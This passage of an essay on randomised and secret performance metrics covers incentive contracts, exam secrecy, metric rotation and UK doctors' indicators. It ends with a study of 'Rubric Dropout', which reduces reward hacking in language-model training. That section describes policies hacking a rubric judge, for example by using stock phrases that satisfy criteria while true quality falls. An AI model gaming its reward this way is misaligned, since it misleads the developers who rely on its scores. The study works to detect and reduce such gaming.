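gap = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / (r · β · (1 − k))

Here λ is how many times harder the second task is, r is the agent's aversion to risk, β is the rate on the favoured task, and k is the other task's rate as a fraction of β. The formula applies when the agent does some of both tasks. The gap shrinks if the agent is more risk-averse, the tasks are more alike, or the two weightings differ more.

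The table assumes that r is 1 and that the metrics have independent errors, each with a variance of 0.06. The total cost of effort is the same in every row. The risk premium is the extra pay the agent needs to accept an uncertain income.

| Pay per unit | Easier task | Harder task | Value of the work | Risk premium | Value minus premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published: 1 on each task | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
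| Coin toss: 2.5 on one task, 0 on the other | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.50 | 0.21 | 1.29 |
| Coin toss: 5 on one task, −2.5 on the other | 0.41 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Principal knows which task is harder: 1 on the easier, 1.5 on the harder | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 1.50 |

With the first coin toss, the gain from better-balanced work is much larger than the risk premium. The toss itself accounts for only 0.02 of the premium. The rest comes from measurement error, which matters more when pay depends heavily on one metric. The second coin toss makes the efforts almost equal, but it magnifies the errors so much that the principal would do better by publishing equal weights.

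### When opacity loses

Ederer and colleagues prove that a published contract is better if the principal knows which task the agent finds harder, as in the last row. It is also better if the agent finds both tasks equally hard, because the agent is then willing to balance the two under equal published weights. If the principal cares little about balance, specialisation is efficient and needs no correction.

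Opacity also does worse if the agent isn't risk-averse enough. Under the first coin toss, an agent whose risk aversion is below about 0.16 drops the harder task completely, so the principal pays for the added risk and still gets unbalanced work.

These results apply only when pay is linear in the metrics after the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the principal could use any formula, however complex, some published contract would provide the same incentives for less pay. MacDonald and Marx address a similar problem with a published, nonlinear contract that gives a large reward for joint success. The argument for the coin toss is that people understand it, whereas they tend to respond poorly to complex schemes. The size of this practical advantage probably varies a lot between workplaces.

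With many tasks, randomising can also save money, because the principal can measure a random few of them. But the model doesn't include manipulation. If an employee can falsify every metric in a few minutes, knowing that only some will count gives them little reason to stop.

### When to announce the test

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) argues that secrecy can also discourage people from trying. The best rule depends on how hard it is to learn the material and to monitor performance. Lazear concludes that the examiner should announce exactly what the test requires when people find learning difficult.

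Suppose an exam can cover two of ten topics, and knowing a tested topic is worth 10 units of effort to a pupil. If the teacher keeps the tested topics secret, learning any one topic is worth 2 units on average. A pupil who needs 1 unit of effort to learn each topic will study all ten, while a pupil who needs 5 will study none. If the teacher announces the tested topics, both pupils will study those two.

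Secrecy therefore increases the total learned if more than a fifth of the class finds the subject easy, but struggling pupils learn nothing. A school could announce the topics for some classes and not for others. This argument doesn't assume that anyone dislikes risk. Secrecy works on pupils who find the subject easy because a one-in-five chance of being tested on a topic is enough to make it worth learning.

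Keeping a test secret takes more than not announcing what it will cover, since people can study past papers. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up more of the state test in earlier years, which suggests teachers had aimed their lessons at those standards. States may also test most often what schools already teach most, so predictability may not explain the whole difference. Still, an examiner who wants pupils to study everything would have to vary the topics more than these states did.

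### Replacing metrics before people learn to game them

A principal can also change the metrics over time. In the job-training programme, the Department of Labor kept changing its rule on when agencies recorded trainees' employment as the agencies learned to game it. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) cites Courty and Marschke's work for this history. It also cites the example of General Electric, where peer reviews distinguished good managers from bad ones for a few years, until employees learned to arrange good ratings for everybody.

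Li and colleagues ask whether a firm should wait for this to happen. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and the firm sees overall output and one additional metric. Each possible metric is more sensitive to one of the tasks, but nobody knows which. A worker who skips a task and gets away with it learns that the metric is more sensitive to the other task, and can keep skipping the same one. Li and colleagues call this "learning by shirking".

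Suppose a worker who games a metric by doing only one of two tasks escapes detection 80% of the time if the metric is sensitive to that task, and is always caught otherwise. The worker must guess which task to choose at first, so the first attempt has a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, the worker knows which task to choose, and the next attempt has an 80% chance. But if there is a 50% chance that the firm will have replaced the metric by then, the next attempt has only a 60% chance, because the worker would have to guess again under a new metric. The worker therefore has less to gain from experimenting, even if the firm never detects any gaming.

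Whether replacing the metric is worth the cost depends on how much the firm and the worker value their future together. If they value it highly, the fear of losing the job prevents shirking and the firm never needs to replace the metric. If they value it too little, no arrangement works and they part. If they value it moderately and replacement is cheap enough, the firm does best to replace the metric with the same probability in every period. If the metric were less likely to be replaced in some periods, the worker could wait until then to experiment.

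The best policy may be different if workers learn a metric's weaknesses mainly through exposure to it. In that case, the firm should keep the metric for a set time and then replace it, accepting that some workers will game it near the end. Li and colleagues think this fits the Department of Labor, which acted only after it had good evidence of gaming.

Both policies depend on the new metric having weaknesses unrelated to those of the old one. If the help desk replaced its count of closed tickets with the percentage of tickets closed, false closures would work just as well as before. A principal may have only a few useful metrics to rotate. It also can no longer compare this year's results with last year's, which would help it detect gaming.

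### What happened when doctors' indicators were withdrawn

Replacing a metric may also mean losing whatever the old one achieved. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* reports that the four UK governments reduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework over time, partly because of concerns that doctors were documenting care without improving it and neglecting unrewarded work. These cuts let researchers see what happens when a metric stops being a target.

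Minchin and colleagues (2018) compared 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 with six that kept them. A later study, *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, summarises their results for patients with serious mental illness. The share of these patients with a recorded body mass index (BMI) fell sharply as soon as the payment for recording it ended. Checks of blood pressure and alcohol use, which still earned payments, barely changed. The later study found a similar pattern with a different method. It also examined the return of the BMI payment, and concluded that the payments had caused the changes.

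However, as Ho and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether doctors stopped providing care or stopped recording it. A doctor may still weigh a patient but no longer record the weight. If so, the fall in recorded checks overstates the harm, and the original rise may have overstated the benefit.

Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, studied a scheme that was replaced rather than simply withdrawn. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, 29 of 36 practices left the national scheme, without financial penalty, for a local one meant to promote more holistic care. Results on the national indicators at the practices that left fell by a small but statistically significant amount. That is roughly what one would expect after a change of targets, and it doesn't show whether the care promoted by the local scheme improved. The practices also chose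 whether to leave.

In both cases, doctors knew which indicators no longer paid. If the scheme instead paid double for a random half of its indicators each year, and doctors didn't know which half, a BMI check would earn them as much on average as when every indicator paid. No study cited here has tested this on doctors.

### Fairness, guidance and trust

One objection to random rewards is that people who do the same work get different pay. In the first coin-toss scheme, the agent's average pay before any fixed sum is 1.24 if the coin favours the easier task and 0.84 if it doesn't. Spreading the same total pay over many small tosses would even out the luck, but the agent would then face less risk and so have less reason to balance the work. Incentives that rely on risk aversion therefore involve some unfairness.

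Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends considering secrecy, randomisation and choosing metrics after the event, but warns that each can conflict with people's need to understand a metric and to get feedback quickly enough to learn from it. A new employee who doesn't know what counts may not know what good work is either. The best answer is to publish the whole list and report results on all of it, keeping secret only which items are paid, just as students know the syllabus but not the exam questions. Publishing the list doesn't help the people in Lazear's argument who give up because it is too long.

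Secrecy also makes it easier for a principal to cheat. Manheim notes that managers can apply metrics selectively to justify decisions they made on other grounds. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, a principal with no favourites who picks the weighting after seeing the results can do at least as well as one who picks it by tossing a coin, because an agent who specialises can expect the principal to choose the weighting that pays less for that speciality. But at the retail bank that Ittner and colleagues studied, where supervisors chose the weights afterwards, employees complained of favouritism.

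A public draw would address this better than discretion does. The principal would publish the possible weightings and their odds in advance, then draw one in front of witnesses once the work was finished. This could also suit governments, which may have a legal duty to explain how they judge people.

### Removing random criteria during AI training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied randomisation to language model training. At each training step, they removed a random share of each question's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a question were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were comparable. The selection changed the next time the question came up.

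The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical questions, whose rubrics averaged 30 criteria, and science questions, whose rubrics averaged 27. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on other questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers against complete rubrics.

Without dropout, the largest policy's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising and reached 72%. The next table shows the stronger judge's scores averaged over steps 400 to 600, when reward hacking was well under way.

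| Model size (parameters) | Medicine, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in most cases. In science, it also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest model at 50% dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

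Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together. If two criteria require the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time, so a trick that satisfies them still earns credit 75% of the time. Removing them as a block raises the chance that both disappear to 50%. In the reported comparisons, this added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the stronger judge's score.

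The medical results are fragile. Yang and colleagues ran every configuration once except the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which they trained twice. One run scored 26.2, as in the table, and the other scored 23.1, slightly below the policy trained without dropout. Whether block dropout looks better or worse than ordinary dropout for that policy also depends on which run is used. The science gains of six or seven points for the largest model are harder to attribute to chance.

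Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. In science, the largest policy peaked at 67.5% without dropout, so stopping near the peak would have worked much better than continuing to train with dropout, which averaged 57.4%. But dropout required no extra judging, while stopping at the right time requires regular checks by a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much per word.

### Whether a policy can be risk-averse

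Bentham's argument seems to fit these results, but it may not apply to a policy trained to maximize expected reward, because such a policy has no aversion to risk. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and an answer meets eight. If the developer scores only five, chosen at random, the answer still earns 0.8 on average. Meeting one more criterion adds 0.1 on average, whether that takes medical reasoning or a stock phrase. In Ederer and colleagues' model, an agent with no aversion to risk responds to the coin toss by doing only the easier task, as it would if the weights were equal and published.

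A developer could discourage uneven answers by changing the reward. Suppose a policy can meet either all of one group of criteria and none of another, or half of each, and a coin toss decides which group counts. If the reward is the share of criteria met, both answers earn 0.5 on average. If it is the square root of that share, the balanced answer earns 0.71 and the uneven one still averages 0.5. But the developer could get the same averages without a coin toss by taking the square root for each group and averaging the two. If only average reward matters, the developer can replace any random reward with its average. Randomising then saves money if judging every criterion is expensive, but in these experiments the judge marked the whole rubric in a single call.

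Secrecy doesn't explain the benefit either, because the policy has no access to the rubric with or without dropout. It learns only from its rewards which features score well.

Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they describe as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. They show that before the rewards are standardised, dropout only rescales the average advantage of one answer over another and adds noise. The noise is largest when the advantage rests on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by meeting one criterion with a weight of 5, and another by meeting five criteria with a weight of 1 each. With half the criteria dropped, both have an average lead of 2.5, but the first lead is either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Noise may slow learning from the first kind of lead more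 than from the second.

This explanation works less well for the stock phrases that worry Yang and colleagues most. Each question gets its own random selection of criteria, so a phrase that satisfies a similar criterion on many questions will still earn a reward on about half of them at every step, which makes the reward fairly steady over a large batch.

Standardisation could also matter. The training procedure removes some criteria, then divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. If it kept only one criterion at a time, the average over many steps would be the same as standardising each criterion separately, which resembles how Xia and colleagues score each dimension separately. Keeping half the criteria would have a similar but weaker effect, because it would sometimes remove the criteria that normally dominate the total.

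Slower learning overall is a less likely explanation. The policies trained with dropout scored about as well on the full training rubrics as those trained without it, and the largest ones kept their lead when Yang and colleagues extended training to two passes through the data. But those rubric scores were mostly above 95%, leaving little room for a difference to show. In science, every answer the largest policy trained without dropout gave late in training also hit the length limit, so cut-off answers may explain part of its low score.

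An experiment that needs little extra computation could separate the effect of noise from that of standardisation. The judge already marks every criterion, so at each step a developer could draw many random selections of criteria, standardise the scores under each one, and average the results before updating the policy. That would remove most of the noise but keep the effect of standardising. If the benefit disappeared, noise would be the more likely explanation for it.
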